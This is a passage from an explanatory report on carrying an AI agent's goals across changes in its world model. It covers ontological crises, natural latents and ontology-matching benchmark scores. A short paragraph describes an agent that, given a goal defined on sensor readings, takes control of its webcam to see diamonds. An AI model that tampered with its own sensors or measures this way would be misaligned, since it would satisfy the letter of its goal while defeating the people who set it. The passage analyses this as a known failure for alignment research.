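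Two mappings tie for best under de Blanc's criterion here. One matches p to "on" and q to "off", and the other does the reverse. Both reproduce every movement and sensor reading, so every term in the sum is zero. Starting from random values, the hill-climbing program should find each of them about half the time, and one of them makes the agent keep the lamp off. Matching each state half to "on" and half to "off" would show that either mapping could be right, but it scores worse because it makes the effect of pressing the button uncertain.

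A different measure of distance would not break the tie, because the two answers differ only in which label goes where, and de Blanc's first condition excludes labels. Any method that uses structure alone will have the same problem. So does definitional equivalence, since it allows swapping two roles that the axioms treat alike. The agent needs something that distinguishes the two states, such as an electricity meter that runs only when the lamp is on, or a record in both models that the lamp was off at noon.

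De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies. An early reader argued on the discussion page *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* that upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was premature. Another complained that the paper gives no reason for using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not even symmetric. The lamp example supports the first objection more than the second, because the missing information is about what the programmer meant.

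### Keeping the old ontology

One could object that the agent never has to give up its old ontology. Suppose its prior (the probabilities it starts with) covers only hypotheses in one ontology, and its utility function uses the same ontology. Whatever it observes, it will look for the best explanation in those terms, and its utility function will apply to every explanation it can consider, so no crisis ever occurs.

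*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses a thought experiment to describe how such an agent could go wrong. The experiment builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power, which considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions affect its sensor readings. A variant, AIXI-atomic, considers only worlds of classical atoms and aims to make as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond is easy to define in its ontology as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

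Our universe is not made of classical atoms, and experiments in quantum physics would soon give AIXI-atomic data that no simple world of atoms could produce. The simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what appears on the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to maximise the amount of diamond in the world outside the simulation. Its utility function stays well defined throughout, but no longer has anything to do with diamonds as we know them. Arbital compares this to an agent that believes in worlds made of quarks but doesn't care what happens in them, which would behave the same way.

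The objection therefore works only if the original ontology can represent the real world directly. A broad enough ontology can, but then the goal becomes hard to state. The full AIXI's hypotheses include every computer program. Some of these programs represent quantum physics well, but no general rule can find the diamonds in an arbitrary program.

De Blanc also mentions avoiding the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. But this gives the agent a reason to tamper with its sensors. An agent whose goal is to see diamonds on its webcam could take control of the webcam. The agent could instead ask its programmers what to do, but if it defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it may be unable to find any in a model based on quantum fields.

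A crisis can arise without new physics. Arbital expects that an agent would much sooner find a more efficient way of representing diamonds, which would raise the same problem. The agent would need a procedure for "utility rebinding", which attaches the old goal to the right things in the new model. Arbital has no formula for this, and argues that the choice can depend on values. For example, once the agent learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. People face a similar question when they learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have only some of them.

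Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default value Y as we valued X. If we cared about warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered movement of particles, we should go on caring about it. The article presents this as a norm, and someone who stopped caring about warmth after learning physics would be just as consistent. The default also gives no clear answer if the old concept splits. If we had valued the heat of a fire and the heat of chili peppers as one thing, we could not learn from physics whether to go on valuing both.

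### Concepts that other models must contain

De Blanc tries to match whole models, whereas Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a single concept is certain to have a counterpart in another agent's model, however strange the rest of that model is. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a die. Alice's latent is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Λᴬ must be a function of Λᴮ, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of Alice's.

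The answer uses two conditions. A latent Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, rolls of the same die tell us something about each other, but only because they tell us about the die's bias. Once we know the bias, one roll is no help in predicting the next. A latent is *redundant* if each part of the world is enough to determine it:

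Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A bicycle's colour is redundant across the patches of a photograph that show its frame, since any one of those patches shows the colour. A latent that both mediates and is redundant is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Temperature is redundant to a close approximation because two well-separated chunks of the gas each give a very precise estimate of it. It also mediates to a close approximation, because chaotic motion scrambles the details and the chunks share almost no other information.

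By Theorem 1, any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. The proof is short in the exact case. Suppose Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant. Given Λ, the parts X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it never varies. So once we know Λ, only one value of Λ′ is possible. Intuitively, X₁ and X₂ both carry the information in Λ′, and Λ accounts for everything they share.

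Theorem 2 assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the observables and that both of their latents mediate. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" follows from Theorem 1. For the "only if", Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ is trivially independent of X₂ once X₁ is fixed. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob may also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, and it therefore satisfies the redundancy condition.

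Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also allow for error, which they measure as entropy. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. In their example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before flipping, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch almost always has the same one. Someone who knows the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the first majority, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair.

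Theorem 1 limits the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ to ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_med is the mediation error and ε_red is the redundancy error. Here that limit is about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell note that a more careful count gives 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly. Someone who knew the coin's exact bias and predicted the majority from it would be wrong about 1.3% of the time.

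Redundancy is a demanding condition, so researchers have also studied a weaker kind of natural latent, called stochastic. X₁ need not determine a stochastic latent, but once X₁ is known, X₂ must add no information about the latent, and vice versa. Wentworth and Lorell announced in 2025 that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, one of the stricter kind does too, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, gives a computer-checked proof developed with language models. The total error of the strict latent is at most a constant multiple of the stochastic latent's.

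Lorell's proof had C = 1,771, so a stochastic latent with an error of 0.001 bits guaranteed only that a strict one exists with an error of at most 1.8 bits, which is more than the uncertainty of a coin toss. Contributors have since reduced C to 96, which lowers that limit to below 0.1 bits. Numerical tests suggest that the best possible value of C is about 2.

### From Alice's utility to Bob's

If Λᴬ = g(Λᴮ), Alice's utility function translates in the same way as in de Blanc's method:

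Uᴮ(λ) = Uᴬ(g(λ))

Suppose Alice wants the temperature of a room to be between 18 and 22°C, and gives such states a value of 1 and all others 0. Bob's model has no variable for temperature, only the average translational kinetic energy of molecules. This energy is proportional to absolute temperature, so g is a known formula from physics. Uᴮ is therefore 1 when the energy is between about 6.03 and 6.11 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and 0 otherwise. This would resolve the crisis of de Blanc's temperature-keeping program if someone knew the formula.

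Theorem 2 proves that g exists but doesn't construct it. Alice can find g if she can run Bob's model and knows which of his variables to set. She sets his latent to some value, has the model generate an example of X₁, and reads her own concept off the example. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the task of finding the right variables in a neural network that has learned to predict the rolls of a die. If a researcher finds directions in the network's internal activity that mediate between the first 100 rolls and the next 100, those directions must encode the die's bias, possibly along with other things. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such directions.

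The function could also be impractically long. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, considers the possibility that a faithful translation of a human concept into an AI's internal language would not fit in the system. Theorem 2 allows this because it puts no limit on the complexity of g.

The theorem is also limited because it concerns observations, while goals guide actions. Alice and Bob might agree about every room either has seen but disagree about what would happen if someone did something new. The function g would then be reliable only for familiar cases.

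### Small errors and rare disasters

Entropy depends only on probabilities, so it does not reflect how much is at stake. Suppose that whenever Bob's model classes an outcome as harmless, there is a 0.1% chance that Alice would call it a disaster. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits

This error of 0.011 bits is about a fifth of the error in the coin example. But if a disaster is worth −1,000,000 and a harmless outcome 0, the expected loss is 1,000. An action with a benefit of 10 looks worth taking in Bob's terms, although its true expected value is −990. If the disaster were a thousand times worse, the expected loss would be a million, but the error in bits would be the same.

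The calculation assumes that the agent comes across misread cases only by chance, but an agent that searches for good outcomes can do much worse. Suppose it has 1,000 plans to choose from, and the translated utility function wrongly gives one disastrous plan the highest score. An agent that picked at random would choose that plan one time in a thousand, while an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan would always choose it.

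*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether its entropy condition implies a function that is right with high probability. It does for concepts with a finite number of values, because a standard result in information theory limits the error rate of the best guess to half the entropy in bits. An entropy of 0.011 bits therefore means an error rate of at most about 0.6%. For a goal, it also matters which cases those errors fall in.

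The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is also more delicate than the other conditions. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes a "tiny mixtures problem", in which arguably small differences between their predictions can make the theorems fail badly. The agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment, but this is least practical for rare disasters, where the predictions of two good models could differ for a long time without anyone noticing. In the discussion of the post, its author mentions a version of the theory for idealised predictors that consider all computable hypotheses, in which differences between the agents' starting assumptions simply add to the error.

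### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that evidence does not determine a unique set of concepts. In his best-known example, a linguist hears speakers of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the linguist cannot tell which by pointing, since wherever there is one there is the other. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that one?" does not help either, because the linguist can always adjust the translation of "same" to fit either meaning. Wentworth and Lorell cite a related argument of Quine's from 1975, that theories with radically different internal structures can make exactly the same predictions.

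Indeterminacy of translation can be harmless to a rule when the whole language is translated together, but it is dangerous when someone moves the rule alone into a system that already has its own way of counting. Take the rule "keep at most three gavagai in a hutch". If a translator reads "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" and leaves the counting words unchanged, a single rabbit breaks the rule, because its legs alone count as four gavagai. If the translator also adjusts the counting words, as Quine allows, the translated rule gives the same verdicts as the original.

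Natural latents only partly answer Quine's argument. However strange Bob's model is, any variable in it that mediates between two parts of the world contains every concept that is redundant across them. Quine's argument still applies to concepts without this redundancy, such as the lamp in the closed room, because the agent's observations are the same whether the lamp is on or off.

In practice, people and machines seem to share many concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. They add that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people can recognise, and that researchers have successfully merged parts of different networks. They also cite a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which suggests that neural networks are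 converging on common representations.

Today's networks learn mostly from human text and photographs, so they may share our concepts because they share our data. Babies share our brains and senses as well. Researchers are also more likely to notice the features of a network that they recognise. This evidence therefore supports convergence among learners like these, but gives much weaker support for convergence among learners with other senses or data.

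A mathematical result by Ziyin and Chuang supports both sides. They studied a type of deep linear network, a simplified neural network whose layers only multiply their inputs by matrices. Most of the best possible solutions for such a network do not share a representation, as Quine would expect. But Ziyin and Chuang prove that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds only solutions that share one. Two networks of different sizes, trained on different data, end up with the same representation in every layer, up to a rotation. The training method thus removes an ambiguity that the data leave open. However, real networks are not linear, and the proof suggests at least six ways this convergence can fail.

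The experiments on planetary orbits are evidence against convergence, even between models of the same subject. In Liu and colleagues' version, whether a network better represented force or the shape of the ellipse depended on how many past positions it could use. Both are established concepts in physics, though, so neither network's concept was unfamiliar to people.

### Would fairness carry over?

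Most of the evidence for convergence concerns physical things, but many goals do not. Wentworth expects most human concepts to translate into the internal terms of a powerful AI, but gives a probability of about 10–20% to the opposite view, which he attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Wentworth thinks nearly every technical approach to AI alignment fails if that view is right. Replying to Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, but that he expects much larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own make-up, such as "easy to understand". He counts human values among these concepts.

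By Theorem 1, Bob's mediating latent determines any redundant concept of Alice's, even if hers does not mediate. One can test whether a concept like fairness is redundant by checking, for each use of "fair", whether two separate parts of the world each contain enough information to determine if the word applies.

Whether equal pay is a redundant concept depends on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a high or a low salary, independently and with equal probability. If X₁ is Ann's salary and X₂ is Ben's, knowing only Ann's leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether the two are equal, which is as far from redundant as a yes-or-no concept can be. If X₁ is instead the company's payroll and X₂ is the bank's record of payments, each contains both salaries, so equality is perfectly redundant. Any model that explains why the two records agree must then contain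 enough information to determine whether the pay is equal.

Some kinds of unfairness show up only across many decisions. Suppose a firm counts as biased if it chose the man in most cases where a man and a woman were equally qualified. This is the coin example with hiring decisions in place of flips. Under the same assumptions, someone who knew the firm's underlying tendency would misjudge whether it was biased about 1.3% of the time after 1,000 such decisions, but about 11% of the time after 11. So the concept translates well for large employers but badly for small ones.

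*Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that even everyday concepts like cars and trees will need structures that combine a few latents. A more general theory, Sam Eisenstat's condensation, covers models with many latents, each of which affects only some of the observations. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026), two models that organise their latents in the best possible way must agree on each latent taken together with those above it in the hierarchy. In its main example, the data are points in several clusters, and the concepts include the centre of each cluster. The theory works well there because a single point gives a fair idea of where its cluster's centre is. Exact agreement requires that a single observation determine every latent that affects it, but one observation of an institution rarely determines how fair the institution is.

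Fairness also depends on a standard, which Alice and Bob may not share. Alice may think equal pay is fair, while Bob thinks people should earn in proportion to what they produce. They can agree on every salary and every unit of output and still disagree about whether the company is fair. To translate her concept, Alice has to translate the facts it depends on and then state her standard as a function of those facts. If she gives Bob only the word "fair", he may attach it to his own standard, and no observation of the company would reveal the mistake.

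Other moral facts leave too few traces for Theorem 2 to cover them. Suppose a manager privately promises Ann a rise, and only Ann remembers it. Whether her pay is fair may depend on that promise, but the payroll, the bank's records and the manager's memory contain no trace of it. The promise is not redundant across any two of these, so the theorem does not guarantee that a model predicting all three perfectly will represent it.

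## How accurately programs match equivalent concepts

Finding counterparts for a rule's terms can take a lot of searching. For example, comparing every class in a mouse anatomy ontology with every class in a human one involves about nine million pairs. Programs called matchers therefore usually propose the correspondences, and researchers have measured the matchers' accuracy every year since 2004.

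### The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) began with two contests in 2004 and has run a joint campaign every year since 2005. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20 matchers took part in that year's campaign, which had 12 tracks, each a set of matching tasks with its own ontologies and scoring.

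The Anatomy track has one task, matching 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy to 3,304 classes of human anatomy. The Conference track has 21 pairs drawn from seven small ontologies about organising academic conferences. MultiFarm uses translations of the same seven ontologies, so a matcher may have to pair a Czech ontology with a Turkish one. Other tracks cover diseases and drugs, archaeology, the circular economy and fan wikis. In a few tracks, matchers must find concepts that only overlap, or combinations of concepts, but in most they only have to find equivalent concepts.

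Experts compiled most of the reference alignments by hand. The published scores imply that the Anatomy alignment contains about 1,516 correspondences. The organisers run a baseline program that pairs only concepts with the same name. On Anatomy, it finds 62% of the reference correspondences, and 99.7% of the pairs it proposes are correct. The organisers therefore also report recall on the remaining, non-trivial matches, which they call recall+. According to OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026), these matches require careful analysis and sometimes medical knowledge.

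The scores below are from the 2025 campaign, which seems to be the latest with a full report. OAEI (2026) lists mostly the same tracks for 2026, plus one on defence and security.

### How a matcher works

In an example from *Evaluating Ontology Matching Systems on Large, Multilingual and Real-world Test Cases*, one ontology has a class SubjectArea and another has a class Topic, and the two classes mean the same thing. A matcher can find such pairs in several ways. Silva, Faria and colleagues (2025) describe most of these methods in *Matcha results in OAEI 2025*, as components of Matcha, the most accurate matcher on Anatomy.

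The matcher first collects the names of each class, including synonyms, and looks for exact matches. Then it scores near matches by comparing letters (as in "Organiser" and "Organizer") or whole words. One measure for words, the Jaccard index, divides the number of words two names share by the number of distinct words in the two names combined, so "Conference Paper" and "Paper" score 1/2. Matcha uses a version that gives some words more weight than others.

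SubjectArea and Topic share no words, so the matcher needs other information. It can search for a third ontology that lists one name as a synonym of the other or has links to both classes. This background knowledge is especially useful in medicine. In the OAEI 2011.5 campaign, the matcher GOMMA found 74% of the non-trivial Anatomy matches with background knowledge and 47% without it. A language model can also turn each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. Some matchers also compare the structure around the two classes, such as their parents and properties.

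All this produces too many candidates, so the matcher must choose among them, usually by allowing each concept at most one counterpart. *Open Ontologies* (2026) presents a matcher that scored 0.182 on Anatomy without this restriction and 0.832 with it. Changing the weight of each kind of evidence moved the score by less than 0.004. Finally, some matchers, such as LogMap, use a reasoner to find correspondences that conflict with the ontologies' axioms, and discard some of them.

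### Results in 2025

The table gives the matcher with the highest F-measure on six tracks.

| Track | Best matcher | Precision | Recall | F-measure | F-measure for identical names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.766 |
| Conference | ALIN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Circular economy | LogMap | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.65 | not given |
| Digital humanities (average) | Matcha | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.64 | not given |
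| MultiFarm (across languages) | LSMatch-Multilingual | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.44 | not given |
| Archaeology, several languages (average) | Agent-OM | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.33 | not given |

On Anatomy, Matcha closes about three-quarters of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. It finds about 1,412 of the 1,516 correspondences and proposes about 73 wrong ones. Nearly all of the 104 it misses link classes with different names.

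On Conference, ALIN closes only a quarter of the gap. For every 100 correspondences in the reference, it finds 68 and adds about 42 wrong ones. The Conference scores also overstate how well some of its rivals perform. LogMap and Matcha attach a confidence score to each proposed correspondence, and the organisers report their results at whichever cut-off gives the best F-measure. Someone matching two new ontologies couldn't choose the cut-off this way, because they would have no reference to check against.

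In the digital humanities, Matcha's F-measure ranges from 0.27 to 0.95 across the eight tasks, partly because the references are small, with 6 to 53 correspondences each. On the biomedical track, the best F-measures without training examples range from 0.715 to 0.908. Training on 30% of the reference raised the F-measure of BioGITOM, a matcher that learns from examples, from 0.640 to 0.787 on one pair of disease ontologies.

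### Comparison with earlier years

Several tracks have run for long enough to compare results over more than a decade.

| F-measure | OAEI 2011.5 | OAEI 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy, best matcher | 0.917 | 0.941 |
| Anatomy, LogMap | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| Conference, best matcher | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Conference, LogMap | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| MultiFarm, best matcher | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Only the Anatomy figures are close to comparable. The organisers have since changed the Conference reference, and the 2025 MultiFarm scores cover other ontologies and more languages. The apparent declines therefore don't show that matchers have got worse, but there is little sign that they have improved much. Matcha has come first on Anatomy every year since its debut, according to OAEI (2022), OAEI (2023), OAEI (2024) and OAEI (2025), and its F-measure did not change between the last two campaigns.

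Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues conclude that existing strategies have reached a "performance plateau". They add that the developers of established matchers tend to work on new tracks instead of improving their results on old ones, which may partly explain the plateau. Individual matchers can still improve quickly. ALIN's F-measure on Anatomy rose from 0.851 to 0.912 in one year, mainly because it found more matches. On the track about fan wikis, DogMa reached 0.90 and became the first matcher to beat the organisers' two simple string-matching programs, the better of which scores 0.84.

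### Language models as matchers and judges

One of the two main ways developers use large language models is to build the whole matcher around one. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes a system that gathers each concept's name, description and logical relations, and searches the other ontology separately with each of the three. It combines the three rankings to choose the best candidates, then has a language model check them in both directions. *GenOM* (2025) presents a matcher that first has a model write a definition of every concept, which gives the matcher more text to compare.

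The other way is to keep an ordinary matcher and use the language model as a judge. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2025) used a model to judge only the correspondences the matcher was uncertain about, and the resulting system ranked in the top two overall on the biomedical track. On the Anatomy track, LogMap alone has a precision of 0.917 and a recall of 0.848, while LogMapLLM, which adds a language model, has 0.964 and 0.842. These scores imply that LogMapLLM proposes about 68 fewer wrong matches and about 10 fewer right ones. It also takes about 500 seconds instead of 8.

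Top scores on the oldest tracks have stayed flat even with language models. Agent-OM came second on Anatomy with 0.92 and fourth on Conference with 0.61. Language models have brought clearer gains in matching across languages. On the multilingual archaeology track, Agent-OM beat the previous year's best average by 0.07 and was the first matcher to propose any correspondences between the French and Italian vocabularies. It might also have raised the best MultiFarm score, but technical problems kept its results out of that track.

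These systems did not use the best models available even in 2025. Agent-OM ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o for the small tasks and on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, for the large biomedical ones. With Llama, it scored 0.211 on a pair of cancer vocabularies where LogMapLLM scored 0.782. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a matcher could do with the models of late 2026.

### Results on unpublished ontologies

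A language model may have read a benchmark's answers during training, since many reference alignments are on the web. Macilenti, Stellato and Fiorelli (2024), in *Prompting is not all you need*, tested whether good results on Conference would carry over to an unpublished alignment. They gave GPT-4 prompts that had worked well on Conference, along with two thesauri used to index official documents, the European Commission's EuroVoc and the Italian Senate's TESEO, each cut down to 300 concepts.

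GPT-4 did much worse on the thesauri. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports that the method lost most of its accuracy. The thesauri differed from the Conference ontologies in three ways that Macilenti and colleagues name as possible causes. The answers were unpublished, there were more concepts to choose from (300 by 300, or 90,000 pairs), and some of the correct correspondences were between a broader and a narrower concept. The experiment cannot separate their effects.

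The Conference track offers a partial check on leaked answers, because the organisers keep its main reference private. Agent-OM scores 0.63 against the older public reference and 0.61 against the private one, a smaller drop than those of ALIN, LogMap and Matcha. Memorising the public answers might have led to a larger drop. The check is only partial because the private reference is a revision of the public one, so memorised public answers would still match most of the private ones.

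*Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) describes a 12-question test on defence ontologies, in which models had to pick the counterpart of a very general class from a list or answer that there was none. A 30-billion-parameter open model got 6 right, and a version with extra training on one of the ontologies got 7. The models succeeded where simple name matching would also have worked, and failed where the standards really differed. Twelve questions are too few to rank the models, and larger models might do better. But those failures matter most for translation, because the easy matches don't need a language model.

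So there is little evidence that gains on public benchmarks carry over. The one direct test found that they did not, but it used an old model and simple prompts, without the search and checking steps of a system like Agent-OM.

### Disagreement over the right answers

All these scores depend on the reference alignment, and there is often more than one. Conference has an original reference, a longer one, and a version of the longer one corrected for logical side effects. Matcha's F-measure is 0.68 against the original and 0.63 against the corrected version. That gap is larger than the gap between first and fourth place in the 2025 results.

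OAEI (2025) also scores matchers against a version of the Conference reference based on a crowd's opinions. A group of people said whether they agreed with each correspondence in the original, and the share who agreed became its confidence value. The confidence of some correspondences fell from 1.0 to nearly 0. The simpler of two scoring methods counts a correspondence as right if at least half the group accepted it.

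The change in the scores implies that the crowd rejected about a fifth of the correspondences that the experts had accepted. The matcher LSMatch has a precision of 0.88 against both versions of the reference, so it has about the same number of right answers in each. But its recall rises from 0.42 to 0.53, so the reference must have shrunk to about 79% of its original size (0.42/0.53). The scores of the other four matchers that give every proposal the same confidence imply almost the same figure. If the experts' reference were scored against the crowd's version as a matcher's output is, it would get about 0.89. The real disagreement could be larger, because the organisers did not ask the crowd for correspondences that the experts had missed.

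Removing the disputed fifth of the correspondences also brings the matchers' scores closer together. Their F-measures range from 0.57 to 0.68 against the original reference, but only from 0.66 to 0.70 against the crowd's. Much of the difference between matchers on this track therefore comes from correspondences that most of the crowd did not accept.

References can also omit correct matches, which then count as errors when a program finds them. Qiang and colleagues attribute some of language-model matchers' low scores to this. Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Crowd-OM*, say that ontology matching typically has no persistent ground truth, because references reflect their makers' opinions. For example, "NCI" usually means the National Cancer Institute, but in Australian research it more likely means the National Computational Infrastructure.

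One proposal is to let a crowd vote on each disputed match, giving more weight to people who do well on questions with clear answers. In simulations with 100 artificial voters, this weighting helped when experts were a minority. But the simulations assumed the existing references were correct, so they cannot show which is correct when a matcher and a reference disagree. OAEI (2026) claims less for its references on the new defence track, calling even the expert-validated ones "silver-standard".

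Experts may also disagree because they have different purposes in mind. *GenOM* notes that the definition of equivalence varies between ontologies and tasks. Someone searching for papers could reasonably treat "reviewer" and "programme committee member" as equivalent, but if the same match were used to translate a rule that forbids reviewers from contacting authors, the rule would also cover committee members who review nothing.

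### Simulated experts

An organisation that translates a rule would probably ask an expert to check the matcher's proposals. The OAEI's interactive track simulates this with a program that answers a matcher's questions from the reference alignment. The organisers can make it give wrong answers at random, at a chosen rate. The results on Conference were:

| Expert | ALIN, F-measure | LogMap, F-measure |
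|---|---|---|
| none | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| always right | 0.790 | 0.723 |
| wrong 10% of the time | 0.708 | 0.700 |
| wrong 20% of the time | 0.635 | 0.683 |
| wrong 30% of the time | 0.574 | 0.680 |

With a perfect expert, ALIN improves more than LogMap, but with an expert who errs 20% of the time, ALIN does worse than with no expert. The expert's answers affect ALIN more because the expert reviews more than 500 correspondences for ALIN, compared with 246 for LogMap.

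An error rate of 30% makes the results so much worse because most of ALIN's questions to the expert are about wrong candidate matches. The published figures imply that only about one in eight candidates is right, or 10 out of 80. An expert with a 30% error rate would accept 7 of those 10 and 21 of the 70 wrong ones, so only a quarter of the accepted matches would be right.

Even the perfect expert mainly removes incorrect matches. ALIN's precision rises from 0.647 to 0.903, but its recall rises only from 0.685 to 0.703. The expert can judge only the candidates that ALIN proposes, so most of the matches ALIN missed are never added. An engineer who needs a counterpart for a particular term in a rule may have to search for it by hand.

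The simulation could overstate or understate how well real checking works. Real experts tend to make mistakes on the same difficult pairs, so a second expert may not catch the first one's errors. But they can also look up definitions, discuss a case and notice a missing match without a prompt. In the simulation, "always right" means agreeing with the original Conference reference, and the crowd rejected about a fifth of its matches.

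### From scores to norms

F-measures are averages over single correspondences, but a rule needs all of its concepts at once. Suppose a rule uses five concepts, each has a counterpart, and the matcher finds each one independently with a probability equal to its recall r. The probability that it finds all five is r⁵:

- 0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15 for ALIN on Conference
- 0.931⁵ ≈ 0.70 for Matcha on Anatomy

With the perfect simulated expert, ALIN's chance rises only to 17%. The best matcher on MultiFarm has a recall of 0.30, which gives it a chance of about 0.2%.

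Independence is a strong assumption, and the true share of complete rules could be higher or lower than it predicts. The terms of one rule often come from the same part of an ontology, so a matcher that lacks the vocabulary for that part may miss them together. The misses would then fall in fewer rules, leaving more rules complete. In the extreme case, the matcher finds either all the terms of a rule or none, and 68% of rules would be complete at a recall of 0.68.

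The misses could also be spread evenly across rules. Many rules combine common terms with one unusual one, such as an exception. In the hospital's deletion rule, "record" and "requested" are ordinary words, but "needed for treatment" is harder to match. If a matcher always found four of a rule's five terms and never the fifth, its recall would be 80%, but no rule would be complete. If the misses were independent, 33% of rules would be.

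| Recall | All five found if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 15% | 0% | 68% |
| 0.931 | 70% | 65.5% | 93.1% |

The lowest figure for Anatomy comes from adding the five concepts' 6.9% chances of a miss, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 34.5%. At high recall, the independence assumption therefore matters less than whether the recall figure applies to the rule. Matcha's recall+ on Anatomy is 0.82, so for a rule whose five concepts all have different names in the two ontologies, assuming independence gives a 37% chance of matching all five, instead of 70%.

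Recall also leaves out concepts that have no counterpart. The Anatomy reference has about 1,516 correspondences for 2,744 mouse classes, so at most 55% of them have an equivalent in the human ontology. The chance that five mouse classes picked at random would all have equivalents is only about 5%.

Wrong matches are harder to notice than missing ones. If an engineer accepts five proposed matches, and each is independently correct with a probability equal to the program's precision, all five are correct 78% of the time for Matcha on Anatomy and 9% of the time for ALIN on Conference. Even when all five are correct, they ensure only that the rule's terms have counterparts, not that the rule gives the same verdicts after translation.

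None of the 2025 or 2026 tracks contains norms, so none of these figures directly measures how accurately programs would match the concepts in a rule. Conference seems a better guide than Anatomy. Its ontologies describe an institution, with roles, submissions and decisions, which norms are often about, and different people wrote them without a shared technical vocabulary. But laws and rulebooks also tend to define their key terms, which the Conference ontologies mostly don't, and a matcher that used those definitions might do better.

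Shared names may be especially misleading for norms, since two laws can define the same word differently. The circular economy track shows that shared names can mislead even when the terms are descriptive. Silva and colleagues report that Matcha made many wrong matches in that track, mostly between concepts with the same name. The organisers found that all of its highest-confidence matches were wrong.

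The items in the OAEI's pharmacogenomics track are the closest thing it has to rules. Each item links drugs, genetic factors and outcomes. One might state, for example, that codeine has no effect on patients with a certain gene variant. Like a conditional norm, an item has no name of its own and is identified by the combination of its parts. No developer entered the track in 2025, so the organisers ran several existing matchers on it, and none matched any of the items. Matcha could match two items in a small trial but ran out of memory on the real tasks. LogMap proposed matches only after the organisers gave the items labels, and even then, changing the drugs and genes in the items did not change its answers.

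## How accurately programs match concepts that overlap or combine

The scores so far mostly measure how well programs find concepts with the same meaning. But people who build schemas independently often divide a subject differently, so many concepts have no exact equivalent. One shop's catalogue might sort gloves by material and another's by use. "Leather gloves" and "gardening gloves" overlap, because some gloves are both, but neither class contains the other. A third catalogue might have only the class "gloves", which is broader than either.

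Other concepts do have an equivalent, but only as a combination of terms. *Complex Ontology Matching with Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) gives an example about academic conferences:

AcceptedPaper ≡ Paper ⊓ ∃hasDecision.Acceptance

Researchers call a match between "accepted paper" and "paper with a decision that is an acceptance" a complex correspondence. To find one, a program has to pick the right parts and join them correctly. Santos Sousa, Lima and Trojahn (2025), in *Improving LLM-based Ontology Matching with fine-tuning on synthetic data*, point out that embeddings can show that FullName is similar to FirstName and LastName, but not that FullName is FirstName followed by LastName.

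### What each relation does to a norm

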